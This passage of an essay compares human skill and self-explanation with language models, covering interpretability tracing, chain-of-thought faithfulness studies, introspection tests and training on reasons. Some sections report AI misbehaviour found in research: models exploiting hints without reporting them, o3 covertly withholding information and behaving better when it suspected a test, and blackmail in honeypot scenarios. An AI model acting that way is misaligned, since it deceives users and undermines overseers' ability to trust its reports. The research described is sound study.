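The same design could test the other predictions. For the second, every training problem would list all three weights as available, and a test problem would list R as missing. For the fourth, some copies would keep the written reasoning in a tenth of their examples. The experimenters could also run a devaluation test by training the model on separate documents in which a customer has closed his shop and wants no more flour. They would then give it an order from him in the usual form. If the model could report that the shop had closed but still listed the weights, it would be like a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants.

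Each condition would need several training runs, because two copies of a model that see the same examples in a different order can behave differently. Testing one copy on a thousand problems would measure that copy precisely but reveal little about the others. The doses also have no exact human equivalent, because nobody knows how many training examples correspond to one problem a student works by hand. Researchers could still compare the shape of the curve with Crooks and McNeil's, for instance by checking whether models also stop finding the short method long before they lose the ability to recover.

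## Can AI models report the reasons behind their answers?

According to the third prediction, if we ask the haulage model why it sends a van round by the ring road, its answer may have little to do with what produced the choice, as with the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's participants gave. Researchers can follow part of what happens inside a language model, which nobody could do with those participants' minds.

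*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and each number usually plays a part in many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of the model's computation using 30 million "features", many of which stand for something a person can name. For each prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others and removed the features that made little difference.

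In an easier case, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. The researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features with California ones in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento".

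For the sum, the model used two routes at the same time:

- A rough route added something near 36 to something near 60 and put the total near 92.
- An exact route looked only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The rough total of 92 and the final digit 5 together give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the rough total only has to be less than 5 away from the correct answer to identify it. Here 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85.

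When the researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues say this mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do them through adjustments to its weights that make its answers more accurate. Its explanation therefore doesn't have to match its method.

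The model's explanation is a correct way to add 36 and 59, and the model may have treated the question as a request for a method. The example is also a single sum, and the researchers say their graphs give satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But the same last-digit feature also helped the model predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it in effect added 36 to 1959 to get 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

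There is no sign that the model ever carried the 1 and later stopped. It is more like the cyclist whose skill was never in words than the driver who forgot about the level crossing.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model's chain of thought might be a better guide to its reasons than an explanation it gives afterwards. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one. If the model switches to the answer that the hint suggests, they check whether the hint appears in its chain of thought as a reason for the switch.

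The best-known test of whether models report the hints they use is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space was not the reason. In the same study, training with rewards made models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is close to a compiled procedure, because the models learned to use the hint without learning to give it as a reason.

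Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The table omits one kind, which only moved that answer to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The last column uses a second method, which accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to three other models.

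| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
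| Somebody obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor's opinion. Almost every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half showed that the answer depended on the professor's opinion. A person might likewise mention a friend's advice but present the decision as entirely their own.

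The low figure for earlier conversations needs some caution. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have switched by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to report. Models switched to an answer in about 3% of runs when it was moved to the top of the list, which gives a rough upper limit for chance switches. They switched in only about 11% of runs when given the claim about an earlier conversation, so chance could account for up to about a quarter of those cases.

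Rates for the same model also vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 39% of cases in Chen's study, 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) and 74.8% in Young's study. Young attributes the difference from Chen's rate to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement. Because each rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, quoting one as a measure of the model's general honesty would be misleading.

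Comparisons within a study are more informative. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's ordinary model described a cue's influence only 7% of the time, far less often than its reasoning model did. This suggests that training a model to reason can improve its reports. A separate test would be needed to show whether training it to answer directly makes them worse.

Young also found that words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models only to select an answer. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

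Models can give misleading reasons even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where models gave the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite just as fluently when the question reverses their order. Reasoning models did this less than others, but they still did it.

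### Preferences that arrive through a tool

In practice, models also pick up cues from emails, files and search results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models with scenarios such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each model received a cue about the user's preferences, for instance that the user was conservative. The cue came either in the user's message or from a tool, and was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails.

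They required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentions the preference. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the preference and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, then *F*(1 − *V*) is the share of all answers that follow the preference without recording the decision. For example, if *F* is 50% and *V* is 40%, that share is 30%.

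All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Misreading the cues explains little of this, since each of the 11 models that took a comprehension test identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

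In some of the silent cases, the model may not have tailored its answer to the preference. Answers took the preferred side only 43 to 58% of the time, and a model that ignored the preference would sometimes take that side anyway. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only scenarios in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but a model can still reach a position for reasons other than the cue.

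Rewarding a model simply for mentioning more cues would also be a mistake. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which adjusts models' activations to make them acknowledge cues, points out that a model also gives a false account when it cites a cue it did not use. The adjustment may even increase the cue's influence by drawing attention to it.

### When self-descriptions are accurate

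Language models can sometimes describe their own tendencies without being told what they are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett (2025) trained models to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices. In a made-up example, a model chooses between flats by the score 0.7 × light − 0.2 × noise + 0.1 × storage, but it sees only examples of choices, never the formula. When Plunkett asked about the weights, the models reported them accurately. Further training in explaining their choices made the reports more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions the models had not learned through this training.

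This counts against a strong form of the third prediction, because these models were trained on choices alone and could still report something accurate about them. Arbitrary weights are also harder to guess from common sense than the reason for avoiding a weak bridge. However, a model could work out its weights by considering a few imaginary flats and noticing which it would choose. That would still be useful self-knowledge, but it is more like inferring reasons from habits, as the driver might, than observing a decision as it happens.

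*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested more directly whether models can detect their own internal states. Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to talk about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference served as a rough pattern for dust. He added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

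Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed and named the injected concept before mentioning it in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most effective strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3%. The injections also did not make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But it missed most injections. In one trial where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

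Another test resembles the choice-blindness experiments with photographs of faces. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it, and asked whether it had meant to. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. The model had apparently checked the word against its earlier internal state, whereas most people in the photograph experiments failed to make a similar check with the faces. But the check can give a wrong answer if that state has been altered, as it was here.

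How researchers ask makes a large difference, as it did with surgeons and typists. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually denied that a concept had been injected, even though its activations clearly registered the injection. The signal weakened in the last layers. When the model first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the share of injections it reported rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected also became more informative, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would take about 3.17 bits, so the model was still often wrong.

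Training also helps models detect such interventions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa trained models to do so with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms, and to name 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training. The same paper describes a less impressive explanation for detection that Lederman and Mahowald investigated, in which the altered activations make the text in the model's context seem improbable and the model reacts to that.

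A model may also detect a concept in its own processing without being able to tell whether that concept caused its answer. The haulage model might correctly report that it is representing the weight limit but be wrong that the limit decided the route.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the information a model can put into words from the rest. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in its vocabulary, they looked for a pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later. They did this by calculating

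*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer),

where *h*(layer) is the activations at one layer, *h*(final) is those at the last layer, and the derivative measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The average covers positions in 1,000 varied texts. Averaging matters because it picks out patterns that make the model generally ready to say a word, rather than ones that happen to produce it in a single sentence.

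These patterns account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, but they have a large effect on what it reports. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport, it chose soccer, but when they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". The model also uses these patterns in reasoning it doesn't write out. It answered "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "6" when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant".

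To find out which tasks depend on the patterns, the researchers gave the model different tasks on the same passages. For a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French", and for a passage with lines of a certain length, they replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
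| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether a sentence in another language has slipped in | Yes | Yes |
| Give the length of the line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Start a new line at the right point | Right point | Same point |

The results were similar across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The model evidently uses both kinds of information in two ways. One use depends on having the information in a form the model is ready to put into words, but continuing the text and breaking the line do not.

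The experiments summarized for general readers in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) did not vary the amount of practice, so they do not show whether practice makes a computation bypass what a model can report. The summary encourages a comparison with people by beginning with how they control their posture and breathing without being aware of it, and continuing text is certainly what a language model has practised most. But Gurnee and colleagues propose calling a computation automatic if it does not depend on the verbalizable patterns, and this definition does not depend on how the model learned the computation.

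A model may still be able to report information that bypasses the patterns. No numbers appeared among the patterns while the model was deciding where to break a line, but they did appear when it had to give the length, which it gave correctly. The experiment did not test whether the model could also report that the length was why it broke the line.

Arithmetic shows the same difference between results and methods. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in turn across its layers. A model may therefore be able to report its intermediate results even if, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, it cannot describe how it added two numbers.

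Removing the ten strongest patterns at each position, across many layers, left Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost as good as before at multiple-choice questions and judging sentiment, but reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Its performance on school mathematics fell less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. So a model that stops writing its steps may at first rely more on these patterns, because it has to keep the intermediate results internally. More practice could then reduce that reliance.

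Researchers could test this with the haulage model by swapping "heavy" for "light" inside it, both before and after training it on ten thousand answers. If practice leaves the model unable to report how it chooses a route, the swap should change both its description of the lorry and its route before training, but only the description afterwards. An unchanged route would not be conclusive, because the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token and could miss a weight limit stored in another form.

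### Borrowed explanations and visible workings

A model learns its explanations largely from text written by people, and many of those explanations were true of their writers. Pupils, for example, carry the 1 when they add. A model that says it carried the 1 may be describing a human method that it did not use. People borrow explanations too, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but a chess player who repeats a teacher's reason for a move has at least looked at the board in roughly the way the teacher did.

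Imitation can also produce a correct explanation by luck. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had carried the 1, its reply would have been accurate even if it had no knowledge of its own workings. Lindsey therefore requires a self-description to depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the description. Researchers can check this by injecting a concept or training in an arbitrary preference, because the usual human explanation would then be wrong.

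Researchers cannot directly rearrange a chess player's thoughts, or make the player forget a position before showing it again with one bishop moved. They can do both with a model, and the second doesn't require access to its activations. If the haulage model cites the weight limit, the firm can change only the lorry's weight in the notices and see whether a fresh copy still answers "ring road".

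## Does teaching the reasons along with the steps keep a skill flexible?

If the haulage firm's model still answers "ring road" when the lorry weighs four tonnes, the firm could retrain it on the weight limit as well as the routes. According to the fifth prediction, this should help mainly with unfamiliar cases. Psychologists have compared teaching people the steps alone with teaching them the reasons too, and AI developers have recently begun to make the same comparison in models.

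### Learning when to press the key

Taatgen, Huss, Dickison and Anderson tested people in 2008 on a simulated flight management system, the cockpit computer where pilots enter their route. Airlines had been teaching its procedures as numbered lists, which pilots found hard to remember and generalise. For example, pilots who could program a landing had great trouble using the same procedure to program a flight towards any other point at a set heading.

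Thirty-one students spent five minutes learning how to redirect a plane. Fifteen studied a list of steps adapted from United Airlines' training. The first step was to press the key for the page that shows the route. The other 16 studied "context" instructions, which also gave each step's conditions and results. For the first step, these explained how to recognise the route page and said to press the key only if that page was not already open.

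Each student then solved 36 problems. They could solve the easy ones by following the procedure exactly, but the medium ones also required a second procedure. The hard ones involved something the instructions didn't cover, such as making a change later in the route instead of at the next point.

| Problems | Correct after learning a list | Correct after learning conditions and results |
|---|---|---|
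| Easy | 90.4% | 93.8% |
| Medium | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Hard | 70.4% | 89.9% |

Only the difference on the hard problems was statistically significant (p = 0.018), which is the pattern that the fifth prediction describes.

Taatgen and colleagues explain the result with a computer model in which each step has a condition, an action and an expected result. For someone who learned the list, the condition for a step is having finished the one before. If they forget a step and get past it by guessing, they lose their place. Someone who learned the conditions can look at the screen and find a step that fits. Production compilation later turns both kinds of step into rules, but a rule learned from the list applies only at its usual place in the sequence.

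The students with the list also often pressed the key for the route page when it was already open, as it was at the start of 32 of the 36 problems. The other students rarely did. Both sets of instructions included a useful check, looking at the map before confirming a change. Taatgen reports on his website that students did this in 46% of trials after learning the list and 71% after learning the context instructions.

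A second experiment, with 40 students, added problems that someone else had apparently left half finished, sometimes with a mistake. Students who had learned the list solved 67% of the problems containing a mistake, and the others solved 78%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but the difference on hard problems was again clear.

The context instructions may simply have been easier to read, so a third experiment gave 100 students one of four more closely matched sets.

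| Instructions | Correct | Time per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| List | 77.6% | 26.0 seconds |
| List, with an explanation of how the screen and keys relate to the route | 82.1% | 26.9 seconds |
| List, with brief conditions and results | 84.9% | 22.3 seconds |
| List, with conditions, results and screenshots | 82.9% | 20.3 seconds |

Students who learned the conditions and results were still faster, but the gain in accuracy was no longer significant (p = 0.10) and was no larger on hard problems than on easy ones. Support for the fifth prediction is therefore weaker than the first experiment suggests. Taatgen and colleagues conclude that explaining how the system works has little or no effect. That conclusion fits the speed results, but students who received the explanation were almost as accurate as those who learned the conditions. With 25 students in each group, the experiment could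 easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Conditions and results are also only part of a rationale. Suppose the haulage firm teaches a dispatcher that lorries over 7.5 tonnes take the ring road and reach the motorway that way. The dispatcher will send a van over the bridge, because a van doesn't meet the condition. But if the council strengthens the bridge, a nine-tonne lorry still meets the condition, and the dispatcher can't tell from the instruction that it could now take the shorter route. To work that out, the dispatcher has to know that the limit existed because the bridge was weak.

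### Knowing why a disease causes its symptoms

Medical students often learn these deeper reasons. For instance, a stroke can make reflexes overactive because it interrupts the nerve pathways that normally regulate them. Woods, Brooks and Norman (*The value of basic science in clinical diagnosis*, 2005) taught 36 undergraduates to recognise four disorders. One group learned how each disorder produces its symptoms, and the other learned how probable each symptom was. The groups did equally well at first, but a week later the group that learned the causes still diagnosed 52% of cases correctly, while the group that learned the probabilities had dropped to 43%.

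Probabilities are hard to remember, which may have put the second group at a disadvantage. Woods, Neville and colleagues (2006) avoided this problem in a follow-up with 58 medical students. Everyone read the same descriptions of symptoms. Some also read about the causes, while the rest read about matters that don't help with diagnosis, such as how common the disease is. Immediately afterwards, both groups diagnosed about 70% of cases correctly. A week later, the students who had read about the causes diagnosed 62% correctly, and the others 51%.

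The two groups remembered the symptoms about equally well after the week. Woods and colleagues suggest that knowing the causes helped students judge which symptoms mattered most in a given case. In *It all make sense* (Woods, Brooks and Norman, 2007), a study with invented diseases, learners who knew the causes did better again a week later (89% against 78%). They also relied more on causal information after a delay, as though they fell back on it when they could no longer rely on the list.

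*The role of biomedical knowledge in diagnosis of difficult clinical cases* (Woods, Brooks and Norman, 2007) comes closest to testing flexibility. Beginners diagnosed cases that included irrelevant findings or described symptoms in unfamiliar terms. Those who had learned the causes did better on both kinds than those who had not, and a week later they still did better on the cases with unfamiliar terms.

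A later study is harder to interpret. In *Exploring cognitive integration of basic science and its effect on diagnostic reasoning*, Lisk, Agur and Woods (2016) taught 43 massage therapy students about four hand conditions. Students who learned the causes scored 65% after a week, compared with 46% for the rest, but most of that gap was already there at the start of that week, when they led by 73% to 58%. The gap may partly reflect prior knowledge, because the same group had also scored somewhat higher before the lesson.

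These studies show that learning the reasons helps beginners when memory fades or a case looks strange. Because the causes they taught stayed true, the studies don't show whether a doctor who knows why a treatment works will stop using it once the reason no longer holds, as in the example of the dispatcher and the strengthened bridge. The findings also may not apply to experienced doctors, who bundle their scientific knowledge under clinical concepts and may seldom use it directly.

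### Routine and adaptive experts

Practice might eventually supply the reasons without any teaching. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. A routine expert is fast and accurate as long as the materials and circumstances stay the same. An adaptive expert also understands why the procedure works. People show this understanding by explaining the principle, or at least by telling good variations of the procedure from bad ones and changing it to suit new constraints.

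Hatano and Inagaki suggest that variation encourages adaptive expertise. A farmer has to adjust to the weather and to differences between plants, and can see what each adjustment does. Someone who grows flowers in a greenhouse with automatic heating and humidity control can succeed for years without learning what the plants need. The haulage student's training is much like growing flowers in that greenhouse, since every lorry is heavy and the bridge never changes.

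Rewards may have the opposite effect, because people working for a reward tend to stick to the version they know is safe. When Hatano and Inagaki told students that somebody would evaluate their translation of a letter, the students spent longer looking up words but did less to convey what the letter implied. A third influence is whether the people around a learner value understanding or just want the job done quickly.

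These were largely speculations, and Hatano's later research found that, contrary to his prediction, practice seldom produced conceptual knowledge. His project report, *Acquisition of conceptual knowledge and metacognitive belief in the course of expertise* (1986), covers abacus users, pianists and children who kept goldfish. The abacus experts calculated very quickly but ignored simpler available methods, much like Luchins's water-jar solvers. The children learned to look after goldfish but generally could not apply what they had learned to other animals.

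If practice rarely produces understanding, teachers have more reason to explain the steps. But a doctor who understands every step of a procedure still needs practice. *Some Kind of Magic?*, a study of doctors who use ultrasound to guide needles into children's veins, notes that researchers increasingly regard routine and adaptive expertise as intertwined, so adaptive expertise is not necessarily a higher stage that people reach after the routine kind.

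### Training models on reasons

Developers can give a model the reasons during training even if they want it to answer without writing them. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), Hsieh and colleagues trained small models on two tasks at once. One marker in the prompt told the student to give the answer, and another told it to give the reasoning that a large model had written. Training minimised

*L* = *L*(answer) + λ*L*(reasoning),

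where each *L* on the right measures the student's errors on one task and λ sets how much the reasoning counts. Afterwards, the student could answer directly.

On one benchmark, a student model with 770 million weights outperformed PaLM, which has 540 billion, after training on 80% of the available examples with the reasoning included. The same student struggled to match PaLM when it trained on all the examples without the reasoning. PaLM had only a few examples in its prompt, so comparing the student's two training runs is more informative. That comparison suggests that reasons can help even on familiar kinds of question, contrary to the fifth prediction. The benchmark did not test whether the student could detect when a reason no longer applied.

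Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024, keeps the reasoning in use. The aim is for a model to reason from a written safety policy before it answers:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and reasons about how the policy applies.
2. A second model, which can also see the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
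3. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and train the model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the policy for itself.
4. Further training rewards answers that comply with the policy.

Guan and colleagues report that this made models harder to trick into giving harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. They also report better behaviour in situations unlike those in training. The model still deliberates about each request, but it now recalls the policy instead of reading it. If OpenAI changed the policy, the model might keep reasoning carefully from the old version, much as Anderson's caller dials Mary's old number. A policy can also state a rule without giving the reason for it.

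In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from users. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after the model learned to reason from principles against them. However, the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. The drop may therefore overstate how much the model would improve in ordinary use. Comparing the model before and after training also cannot separate the effect of the principles from that of the good examples.

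Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) gives a more direct comparison of training with and without reasons. It used honeypots, test scenarios that tempt a model to do something wrong, such as blackmail. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), training on responses that resisted the temptation lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. The researchers then added deliberation about the model's values to the same responses, leaving the prompts and final actions unchanged. Training on these rewritten responses lowered the rate from 22% to 3%.

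The reasons seem to have made a large difference, but the rewritten responses also taught the model to deliberate before acting, and almost any kind of deliberation might reduce misbehavior. Training a model on responses with equally long deliberation that never mentions why blackmail is wrong would help separate the two explanations.

A second result is better evidence that the lessons carried over to new situations. Anthropic also trained Claude on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations reduced misbehaviour as much as 84 million tokens of artificial honeypots. Claude had to make the choice itself in the honeypots but only advised the user in these conversations, so it can't have been repeating a practised response to the test.

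Anthropic concludes that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone and that combining the two appears to work best. It also found that other changes to the training data helped, including improving the responses and adding definitions of tools, even though the model never used those tools. Some of the benefit of a rewritten dataset may therefore come from its quality or variety rather than from the reasons it contains.

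The reasons can also come before the demonstrations. In what Anthropic calls model spec midtraining, a model trains first on artificial documents that discuss its Model Spec, a statement of how it should behave, and then on examples of that behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports that models trained this way kept to their intended values significantly better, even in situations that training had not covered. Because the reasons are in separate documents, the examples don't have to become longer. But the documents teach both what the spec requires and why, so a fair control would be a model trained on as many documents that state the rules without the reasons.

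### When the reasoning is wrong but still helps

Two experiments from 2025 suggest that training a model on bad reasoning often does little harm, although it should do harm if models learn from the content of the reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on long chains of thought. When every chain ended in a wrong answer, the model's accuracy was only 3.2% lower than when the chains were correct. Shuffling or deleting steps lowered accuracy much more. The model seems to have learned mainly the form of the reasoning, such as how to set out steps in order and go back to check them.

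A chain with a wrong answer may still contain mostly correct steps, and Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics, so the training could have taught it to apply that knowledge over more steps. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly and colleagues excluded both explanations by training models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of a search for the path. Models trained on mazes paired with unrelated records performed about as well as models trained with the right records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar mazes.

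These experiments suggest that a higher score is weak evidence that a model has learned the reasons in its training data, which makes the missing control in the blackmail experiment more important. The content of the reasoning may still matter in other tasks. The correct path through a maze is in the training example whether or not the search record is relevant, so the model can learn from the paths alone. The haulage student can't learn the weight limit from the answers alone when every lorry in its examples is heavy. It might learn from irrelevant reasoning to think for longer about a van, but it wouldn't learn that the limit is 7.5 tonnes.

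### Using a reason or reciting it

Even in people, correct answers and good explanations are weak evidence of having used a reason. In *Guessing right*, a study of 148 medical students, about 7% of the explanations for correct diagnoses were wrong, and in one case of heart failure 30% were. A model could also state the right reason without using it.

The firm could find out by teaching two students the same routes for different reasons. Every lorry in the training examples would be both heavy and tall, and every answer would be "ring road". One student would learn that the bridge into town is too weak for heavy vehicles, and the other that a beam across it is too low for tall ones. The firm would then test both students on vehicles for which the two reasons lead to different routes.

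| Test case | Route if the student uses "the bridge is weak" | Route if the student uses "the beam is low" |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy, tall lorry, as in training | Ring road | Ring road |
| Heavy, low lorry | Ring road | Bridge |
| Light, tall van | Bridge | Ring road |
| Heavy, tall lorry, after the council strengthens the bridge but leaves the beam | Bridge | Ring road |

If each student gives its reason correctly but both always choose the same routes, they are reciting the reasons rather than using them. If their choices differ as the table predicts, the reasons must have caused the difference, because everything else in their training was the same. This design also controls for form, since the two sets of reasons can have the same length and layout.

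The test in the last row shows whether a student has learned the reason or only a condition. A student that had learned only "heavy lorries take the ring road" would pass the second and third tests but fail this one. As in the experiment with the baker's weights, the firm should run every test with and without written reasoning, to see whether a student needs to deliberate to use the reason.

When the reasoning is on, the firm can also edit it partway through, such as by changing "9 tonnes" to "5 tonnes", and let the model continue. If the answer changes to the bridge, the written weight was affecting the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored its reasoning or reread the notices and found the correct weight.
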